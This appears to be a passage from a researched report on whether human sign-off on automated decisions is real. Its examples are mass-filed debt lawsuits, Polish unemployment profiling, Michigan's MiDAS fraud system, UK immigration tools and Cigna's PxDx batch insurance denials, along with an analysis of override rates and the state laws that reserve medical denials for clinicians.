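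The one lawyer's 138,000 suits come to 276 every working day, or at most 104 seconds each. A regulator who looked only at the ratio of cases to qualified staff would have missed this, because the firm's 350,000 suits, spread evenly over eight to 16 full-time lawyers for four years, would allow about 11 to 22 minutes each. A caseload limit therefore has to count the cases that each named person signs. Proving the Bureau's claim of under a minute takes logs or testimony as well as that count.

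Hanna argued unsuccessfully that the Bureau had no power over the practice of law, and settled in December 2015. The firm and its partners paid $3.1 million, or about $9 per lawsuit, according to Collection Advisor's *CFPB vs Hanna Settled in $3.1 Million Consent Order*. At $60 an hour, a low rate for a lawyer, $9 pays for nine minutes of review, so skipping review might have been profitable even with the fine. The order also barred the firm from suing without specific documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable, which probably mattered more.

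Separately from Bock's case, Pressler accepted a similar order in April 2016 over what the Bureau called "mass-produced" lawsuits (insideARM's *Attorney Meaningful Involvement Case Sent*). The Bureau found that the firm had filed hundreds of thousands of suits and that its lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on one. The firm and two partners paid $1 million, and they too had to obtain documents before suing.

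A document requirement is easier to enforce than a duty to pay attention, because an inspector can check whether the contract is in the file. It also gives the lawyer something to review. Gulko had approved the suit against Bock without seeing the card agreement or the papers that transferred the debt, according to Midpage's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2014). More time would not have helped him much, because all he had on the screen was a form filled in by software.

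### The case the Bureau lost

In 2017 the Bureau sued an Ohio law firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, over letters and phone calls demanding payment. CFPB's *Complaint* (2017) alleged that the letters and calls misrepresented how far lawyers were involved. According to CFPB's *Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge was free to reject, found the letters misleading but also found that the Bureau had not proved that lawyers were not meaningfully involved. In July 2018 the judge adopted only the finding that favoured the firm and ruled for it on every disputed issue.

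He did so while accepting much of the Bureau's account of the facts. The firm did not require a lawyer to review each account before a letter went out, and its lawyers formed no professional judgment on whether a particular debt was valid, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB loses FDCPA lawsuit against law firm* (2018) reports. The lawyers satisfied the court through their work on the process as a whole, which included vetting clients and the kinds of debt they sent, approving the standard letters and overseeing the checks that screened out accounts. The judge called this meaningful and substantial involvement. He also found no evidence that the mention of lawyers had influenced anyone's decision to pay.

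Weltman also benefited because Richard Cordray, the Bureau's director when it sued, had earlier hired the firm to collect debts for the State of Ohio, using much the same letters. Jones Day (2018), whose lawyers defended Weltman, reports that the court adopted this as a finding of fact.

*Weltman* can be reconciled with *Bock*, since a letter requests money while a lawsuit can end in a court order to pay it. But *Weltman* is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, in which approving a standard letter was not enough. If "meaningful involvement" can mean designing and supervising the process, a lender could let software reject every applicant and claim to comply with a delegation cap because employees had tested the model. Timestamps would not help enforce the cap, because nobody would have claimed to review the cases and there would be no review times to examine. A law meant to ensure that a person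 considers each case would have to require that explicitly.

### The doctrine and its enforcement in 2026

Nobody has defined meaningful attorney involvement as a number of minutes or a list of steps. The Bureau tried in 2019, proposing to protect lawyers who personally reviewed the supporting information and drew their own conclusions before suing. It left the proposal out of its final debt collection rule in 2020, so the standard still comes from court decisions that are not fully consistent.

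Private suits have become harder to bring. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court again narrowed what counts as a concrete harm. A debtor who owes the money may struggle to show that an unread complaint caused such harm. A person who wins an individual case can collect their actual losses and legal fees, but at most $1,000 in additional damages.

The Bureau has also pulled back. In an internal memo in April 2025, it told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more enforcement to the states. In July 2025, Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. Law firms' computers presumably record review times in more detail than they did in 2011, but fewer federal officials can ask for those records.

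## Benefits officials who rarely overruled the computer

Polish job centres recorded how often staff disagreed with the computer, which the law firms' timestamps could not show. From 2014 to 2019 their software sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. A client counsellor on staff had the final say. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, about one in 170.

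### How 24 answers produced a profile

Poland's labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when the country had more than two million unemployed people and little help to offer them. In 2011, fewer than 13 in every 100 had received training, subsidised work or similar support, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. They reconstruct the scoring from ministry documents:

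1. The software answered eight of 24 questions from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and education.
2. A counsellor interviewed the person and answered the other 16 by choosing from preset lists. The ministry advised counsellors to keep these lists hidden, in case people tailored their answers.
3. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant poorer prospects.
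4. It added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, applied fixed multipliers and compared the result with cut-off points to choose a profile.

Each profile opened up different help. The shares come from the Berlin research institute HIIG:

- Profile I (2% of unemployed people) was for those with the best prospects. They could get job placement and, where a job centre saw a reason, some other services, such as a subsidy to start a business.
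- Profile II (65%) gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work.
- Profile III (33%) shut people out of all the regular programmes. They could join special programmes or outsourced services, but job centres hardly ever ran any.

The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs. But the ministry did no statistical analysis of needs or job prospects when it set the cut-offs. It tried different formulas on pilot data until they put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Later it quietly changed the target to 15–70–15, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people.

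### Why counsellors left the profile alone

Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the scheme using figures from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote the study, later said in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that counsellors rarely overruled the computer mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

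The ministry's own figures support the first reason. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes:

5.2 × 60 seconds / 16 questions ≈ 20 seconds per question

In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. That time had to cover asking, listening and data entry, as well as any thought about whether the result made sense.

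The software gave counsellors reason to fear repercussions. Those who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. They could accept a profile without explanation. A counsellor with mild doubts therefore had good reason not to raise them, and the 0.58% probably includes only disagreements strong enough that counsellors were willing to justify them on record.

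Staff accepted the results despite widespread dissatisfaction with profiling. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff rather than job centres.) Many counsellors also knew they could change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once.

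The 0.58% figure also excludes some of the influence counsellors had. The question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, and homelessness was not one of them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors chose the nearest available answer, such as "health restrictions". One strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score. When a counsellor chooses answers to get a particular result, the software records agreement, so the counsellor's influence is hidden. That influence does not always help the person concerned.

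Later research by the same pair, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, puts corrections at "below 4 per cent". This is less precise than the 0.58% figure, but it still means counsellors accepted at least 24 of every 25 profiles.

### How the Polish scheme ended

The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules to Panoptykon, but in 2016 an administrative court ruled that they were public information. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending, found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal.

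In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* that the law was unconstitutional because it let a minister decide which personal data to use for profiling, when parliament should have done so in statute. The Tribunal let the provision stand for another 12 months before it lapsed, and upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The Tribunal never had to decide whether the counsellors' review was real, so the case did not test how strong an overrule rate of 0.58% is as legal evidence.

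### Michigan's two error rates

Poland never measured how many profiles were wrong. Michigan did go back over its computer's decisions, and it counted those with human involvement separately.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties. Northern Express describes a claimant with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks. She reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without any human review. She had collected only $2,000 in benefits. State law at the time set penalties of 400%, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

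The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. The results appear in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

People often quote a higher error rate, 93%, for the fully automated findings. That figure comes from a first review of about 22,000 cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, while the 85% comes from the complete review. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gave 93% as the system's error rate.

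Fraud findings with human involvement held up much better than those without it, which suggests that the investigators helped. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and hearing the claimant's side may have mattered more than the investigator's judgment.

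In most reversals, the agency concluded that claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In some, it had new information that investigators could not have seen at the time of the original decision.

The most useful evidence is a breakdown that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published partway through its review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings that had involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

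Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging her earnings over the quarter assigns $400 to every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported none, so she looks like a fraudster.

The federal labour department later disallowed this averaging. Until then it was the agency's own method, so an investigator could study a file for an hour, apply the method correctly and still get the wrong answer. All other reasons together account for reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed. More time or attention would not have fixed the averaging, because staff needed the authority to reject the rule.

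The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and an agreement in a federal lawsuit confirmed the change in 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). A new state law also barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. That rule would have prevented the 40,195 fully automated findings. It might have prevented few of the other 22,589, which already had some human involvement.

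The agency had gained from the errors. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, as SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports. Besides the $20.8 million in refunds, claimants won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

### A reason to reject, none to accept

The UK's Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends what officials should do next about a person, such as preparing their removal from the country or cutting off their access to benefits. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

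Rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, according to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) by the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained training manuals through freedom of information requests. Caseworkers have to give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. In the version for removals, they also have to update other systems after a rejection, and they have 20 days to reconsider it, compared with five days for an acceptance.

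The explanation is less demanding than it sounds, at least for removals, because the caseworker picks a reason from a menu and doesn't have to write anything. According to the manuals, these reasons help the Home Office find faults in the rules or data. But the menu includes "reason not listed", and the Home Office's own evaluation found that staff chose it disproportionately often. Requiring reasons only for disagreement can therefore discourage staff from disagreeing without producing much useful information when they do.

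The evaluation also noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the recommendations had improved. The Home Office is well placed to investigate, because it keeps recommendations for at least five years and its managers can produce reports on all activity in the system.

The Home Office denies that IPIC makes decisions. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting them. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because a caseworker still has to enter it in another system. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from the tool every year. In its *Decision notice* (2024), the ICO accepted that IPIC is not an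 automated decision-making tool. But the dispute was about how much of the manuals the public could see, and the ICO relied on the manuals and the Home Office's explanation without testing how caseworkers behave.

Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International filed a data protection complaint in August 2025, arguing that the review is not meaningful under the old Article 22. The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint.

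The complaint also covers a tool for people whom the Home Office tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. The tool recommends either keeping an ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, it cannot recommend ending the tracking, and the form it generates has no standard text for doing so. A caseworker who thinks a person should not be tracked at all has no obvious way to overrule the tool. The second check on caseworkers' decisions can send back a decision to remove an ankle tag, but it apparently produces only feedback if the caseworker keeps the tag on.

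### Robodebt and recent findings

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took officials out of the process instead. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over fortnights, much as Michigan averaged quarterly wages, and demanded repayment where the result did not match what they had reported. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches before raising a debt, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove the computer wrong. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

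Robodebt would have been an easy case for a delegation cap because the government did not claim that an official had considered each debt. Poland's scheme would have been much harder because every profile went through a counsellor.

Australia has since had a related problem. In August 2025 its Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. A 2022 change in the law required human judgment by giving officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, but nobody had built a step for this into the software. The system went on cancelling payments as before, and more than 900 people were affected.

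In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. In one example, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The EDPS report offers guidance and is not based on inspections of any agency, so it is better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails.

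Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Polish case. Earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. She argues that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shape whether staff can oversee a system. This affects the choice of remedy, because training Polish counsellors about automation bias would not have given them more than the 20 seconds they had per question.

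### What an overrule rate can and cannot prove

An overrule rate depends on the software as well as the reviewers. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers change, and f the share of correct ones that they change by mistake. The overrule rate r is then:

r = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × f)

A regulator who knows only r cannot work out c, which is the figure that shows whether review works. Take 10,000 recommendations and the Polish rate of 0.58%, and assume that every change is correct. Reviewers change 58 recommendations, and all of these situations are possible:

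| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (0.58%) | 58 | 100% | 0 |
| 500 (5%) | 58 | 11.6% | 442 |
| 4,400 (44%) | 58 | 1.3% | 4,342 |

The overrule rate is the same in the first and last rows, even though the first has excellent software and perfect review, while the last has software that is wrong nearly half the time and reviewers who make practically no difference.

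Now suppose an independent audit shows that the true error rate is 5%. The same 58 changes are then strong evidence against the reviewers, who must have missed at least 442 of the 500 errors. If some of their changes were mistakes, they missed even more.

A higher overrule rate is not necessarily better. Suppose the decisions are yes or no, the software is still wrong in 5% of cases, and a regulator expects reviewers to overrule 5%. A lazy reviewer can satisfy the regulator by changing 500 of 10,000 recommendations at random. On average, this corrects 25 errors and spoils 475 correct decisions, leaving 950 errors instead of 500. A minimum overrule rate would therefore be a bad legal requirement, though an unusually low rate is a good reason to investigate.

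Michigan's figures have the opposite gap from Poland's. The agency reported how many of the investigators' fraud findings it later reversed, but not how many of the computer's accusations the investigators had rejected. Without that number, the 44% reversal rate doesn't show what share of the computer's false accusations the investigators caught. Suppose they received 1,000 accusations, every rejection was correct, and 44% of the accusations they confirmed were false. If they rejected 50, then 418 of the 950 they confirmed were false, so they caught 50 of 468 false accusations, or 11%. If they rejected 500, then 220 of the 500 they confirmed were false, so they caught 500 of 720, or 69%.

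A regulator therefore needs to know both how often reviewers overrule the software and how many errors remain in the cases they approve. Logs can show how often they overrule it. Finding the remaining errors takes an independent recheck of approved cases, which can also miss some, as the smear laboratories found. Planting errors is a more direct way to measure the share that reviewers catch.

Anyone rechecking decisions also needs a standard for what counts as wrong, and Poland had none. The ministry had set the cut-offs to produce groups of a chosen size, so a profile could follow the formula exactly and still have little to do with what the person needed. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found almost no errors.

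When the software's error rate is unknown, comparing reviewers' overrule rates is more informative than looking at the average. If a job centre assigns cases at random, the software is equally accurate for every counsellor, so a large gap between two counsellors' overrule rates must come from the counsellors or from chance. A regulator could also stop requiring staff in a few offices to justify overruling the software and see whether the overrule rate jumps, which would mean that staff had been keeping their disagreement to themselves.

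The Polish figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. If each counsellor had profiled 234 people and all were equally willing to make changes, an overrule rate of 0.58% would mean about 1.4 changes each. By chance, about 26% of counsellors would have made none:

(1 − 0.0058)^234 ≈ 0.26

In fact, 50.7% of the counsellors had never changed a profile. Some may have been new to the job or had simpler cases, but the gap suggests that a sizeable group hardly ever overruled the computer, whatever it recommended.

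## Cigna doctors who signed insurance denials in batches

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse to pay for care on medical grounds only after a doctor has reviewed the claim. The reviewers are usually medical directors, who are doctors employed by the insurer. State regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgment. California reserves the decision to deny a request for care "for reasons of medical necessity" for licensed physicians and other licensed professionals who are competent in the clinical issues.

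The rule does not cover every refusal. For example, software may reject a bill because the patient's insurance has lapsed, since nobody needs medical training to establish that.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were signing denials in bulk without opening patients' files.

### How a mismatch became a denial

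Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and has used it for more than a decade. It applies to bills that arrive after treatment:

1. The patient's doctor sends Cigna a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. For a vitamin D test, more than 200 diagnosis codes qualify.
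3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs off on the denials in batches.
5. Cigna sends the patient a letter saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Another former official recalled thinking that the legality of the idea might be unclear, but Cigna's lawyers approved it.

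### The hours behind 300,000 denials

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is two and a half weeks of work for one person. A few doctors handled most of the claims. Cheryl Dopke denied 121,000 in January and February, Richard Capek handled more than 80,000, and Paul Rossi more than 63,000. If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, these three doctors account for almost nine-tenths of it.

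Cigna has told a court that the 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. But Dopke's caseload sets a limit of its own. Assume that she worked 40 eight-hour days in those two months and did nothing else:

40 × 8 × 3,600 seconds / 121,000 claims ≈ 9.5 seconds

Cigna could argue that she had time to read a patient's records only if it disputed the number of claims as well as the timing. It did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

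A doctor may not need much longer than this just to confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a list. More time would also have helped little, because the doctors were not looking at the records that might have justified the test. Two of them complained that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient. The New Jersey debt lawyer who spent four seconds on a lawsuit had the same problem.

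### Why small denials needed cheap review

The usual review of a claim, by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. For a cheap test, Cigna spent less by paying the bill without review.

A company presentation from 2014 shows how PxDx changed this. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million:

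$2,400,000 / 17,800 ≈ $135 per denied claim

Suppose a proper review cost $200. Cigna would have lost $65 on every denial, so it would probably have kept paying the claims. Reviewing all 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, but Cigna gained only the $2.4 million by skipping the reviews, because paying the claims would have been cheaper than reviewing them.

The requirement for a doctor's review, if insurers obey it, therefore improves individual decisions and also makes many small denials not worth issuing. Patients benefit when the tests are useful, but everyone who pays premiums also pays for the useless ones. Muney defended PxDx by saying that manual review would add administrative expense and that the system caught unnecessary or even harmful care.

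### Appeals that hardly anyone makes

Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would do so after a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, an insurer that wrongly denied claims of equal value would keep 95% of the money. A successful appeal only makes the insurer pay what it already owed, so appeals do very little to deter wrongful denials unless a regulator adds a penalty.

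Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Most patients lack his medical training, and many would pay $350 to avoid an appeal.

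In a 2023 letter to Cigna, congressional committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited much higher figures from the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on the federal programme for older Americans). ProPublica reports that patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before treatment, and won about 80% of those appeals. If patients also won 80% of PxDx appeals, the 50 appeals from every 1,000 denials would lead to 40 reversals, and the other 950 denials would go unchecked.

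But the 80% may not apply to PxDx denials, and it doesn't show that 80% of them were mistaken. A patient waiting for treatment has more reason to appeal than one disputing an old bill, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Low appeal rates weaken any regulator that waits for complaints. Washington State's insurance commissioner said in 2023 that he and his colleagues were searching their complaint records for signs of automatic denials. Patients could not easily have described this practice in a complaint, because the letter van Terheyden received carried a doctor's signature. And if a hospital absorbs the unpaid bill, the patient may have nothing to complain about. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the patients who sued Cigna alleged that it relied on PxDx because so few people appeal that the company would not have to answer for wrongful denials.

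### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) rejects the description of PxDx as an algorithm or AI and calls it simple software for matching codes. It adds that the review takes place after treatment, so it affects payment and not whether a patient gets care. In a longer statement, Cigna makes these further points:

- PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that are medically necessary only for specific diagnoses.
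- The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- After a denial, the patient's doctor can discuss it with a medical director, resubmit the claim with a corrected code or appeal.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for the denied service.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes. (ProPublica says that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds.)
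- The savings go to Cigna's clients, mainly employers, and the medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna gave its fullest account of the doctors' role in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information", and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. It said they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical research, and that its letters gave patients the reason for the denial and explained how to appeal.

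A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though it is not machine learning. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission makes the dispute over the word less important, but it does not show who made the decision, because Cigna counts the doctor's sign-off as part of the process.

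The 94% figure also does not show whether the doctors' review was nominal. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them without involving a doctor. The relevant figure is the doctors' overrule rate, the share of mismatches they decided to pay, which Cigna's public reply does not include.

Cigna's better argument is that it relies on coverage policies. If a policy correctly lists every diagnosis that justifies a test, a doctor has little to add. But then the policy and the software make the decision, and the doctor's signature is a formality. A doctor's judgment is useful when the list does not fit the patient, and the doctor is unlikely to notice that from two codes.

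### What the judge allowed and dismissed

Six patients with insurance through an employer filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. The two federal claims fall under ERISA, the law on employee benefits.

| Claim | Ruling | Patients who could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna owed them the denied benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed | None |
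| Cigna breached its duty to follow the plan's terms (ERISA) | Allowed in part | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Allowed in part | Dababneh, Abbas |

The claim for benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Drozd let them try again, but they chose to continue with the rest of the case.

In their second claim, the patients said their plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity. Cigna replied that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used PxDx. Drozd held in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

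He applied the same reasoning to California's rule on who may deny care, the basis for the patients' unfair competition claim. If doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even oversee the algorithm. He thus treated seconds per case as evidence of nominal sign-off. His reasoning also differs from the *Weltman* ruling on debt collection letters, where lawyers' supervision of the process was enough.

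At this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd decided only that the conduct they described would break the rules, without deciding whether Cigna had done it. He also did not discuss whether a bill sent after treatment is a "request for authorization" under the California statute, so Cigna may still raise that point.

Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue the last two claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company had sent no PxDx denial letters for their insurance claims, and they had no contrary evidence. Randall Rentsch lost his unfair competition claim because, by his own account, a 2016 letter had mentioned PxDx, although he says he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's 2023 article.

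The ruling also matters for any state that wants to reserve decisions for humans, because ERISA overrides most state laws that affect employee benefits, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's rule fits this exception because it stops insurers from selling cheaper cover that lets anyone or anything other than a clinician decide medical necessity.

In August 2026 the case was still more than a year from trial, which an earlier order had set for 30 November 2027. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August, names only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides agreed to question Cigna's last corporate representative in mid-October. They also asked the judge to let the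 patients request class-action status by 29 October, with the final written arguments on it due in March 2027. Patients in Connecticut are also suing over PxDx, and the two cases share evidence.

### What an examiner sees in a claim file

State insurance departments can investigate how an insurer treats its customers without waiting for a patient to sue. In these investigations, called market conduct examinations, examiners typically get a list of the claims that the insurer handled in a given period, draw a random sample and check each file against the law and the policy. They check whether the insurer decided on time, gave a reason and paid what it owed. The handbook of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, sets a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims.

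This method could easily miss PxDx. By Cigna's account, PxDx denials are less than 1% of its claims. If the share were exactly 1%, a random sample of 100 claims would contain one on average, and would often contain none:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Even if examiners treated every PxDx denial as an error, they would expect an error rate of about 1%, far below the benchmark. They can avoid this problem by separately sampling denials made on medical grounds.

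They would then have the same problem that bank examiners had with foreclosure papers. Each file might contain a procedure code, a diagnosis code that does not justify the procedure, the matching policy and a letter with a doctor's signature. Nothing in the file would show that the same doctor had signed thousands of other denials that day.

The evidence was in another record, a monthly spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. An examiner who asked for it could have divided a doctor's working hours by the number of cases and seen how little time there was for each. To establish what the doctors read, the examiner would also have needed logs of which records they opened.

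### The insurance regulators' AI questionnaire

The NAIC has been testing a common set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) describes four parts:

- Exhibit A asks how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers how it governs AI and assesses the risks, and comes as either a checklist or a set of written answers.
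- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data that the models use.

Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds that the tool separates systems that support, augment or automate decisions. A delegation cap needs a similar distinction, but here the insurer classifies its own systems. Cigna could say that PxDx only augments its doctors' decisions, since a doctor signs every denial. To test that claim, an examiner would have to ask for caseloads, review times and overrule rates. Cigna could also leave PxDx out on the grounds that matching codes is not AI. The examiner could prevent this by asking about all software that recommends denials.

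Twelve states, including California, Connecticut and Maryland, planned to take part in the pilot. It began in March, and regulators have used the tool in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and general inquiries, according to NAIC (2026). Its use is voluntary for regulators, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). Industry groups heavily criticised the project before it started, Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

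When the NAIC gave a progress update in August 2026, surveys of the participating companies were due to continue until the end of September. It has renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make its purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the tool is a way to gather evidence, not a law, rating or certification scheme. An insurer's good answers should therefore not count as official approval of its reviews. The NAIC has also extended the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. That extension would not cover a system like PxDx, which does not use machine learning.

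Two of the pilot states are considering further steps. California's insurance department is surveying insurers about how they use and oversee AI, with answers due on 30 December. It has also scheduled a public workshop for 15 December that will cover human oversight (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026).

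### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Since ProPublica's report, several states have passed laws about the use of software in medical denials. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use to review medical necessity, so it covers code-matching software whether or not that software counts as an algorithm. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Regulators may inspect the tool.

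Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, deals more directly with batch approval. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, including denials of claims for treatment already given. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Texas took a different approach in 2025 with SB 815, which bars an automated system from "wholly or partly" making a denial on medical grounds and lets the insurance commissioner audit the use of such systems at any time. The word "partly" may cover software that recommends a denial to a doctor, although an insurer could argue that a recommendation is not part of the decision.

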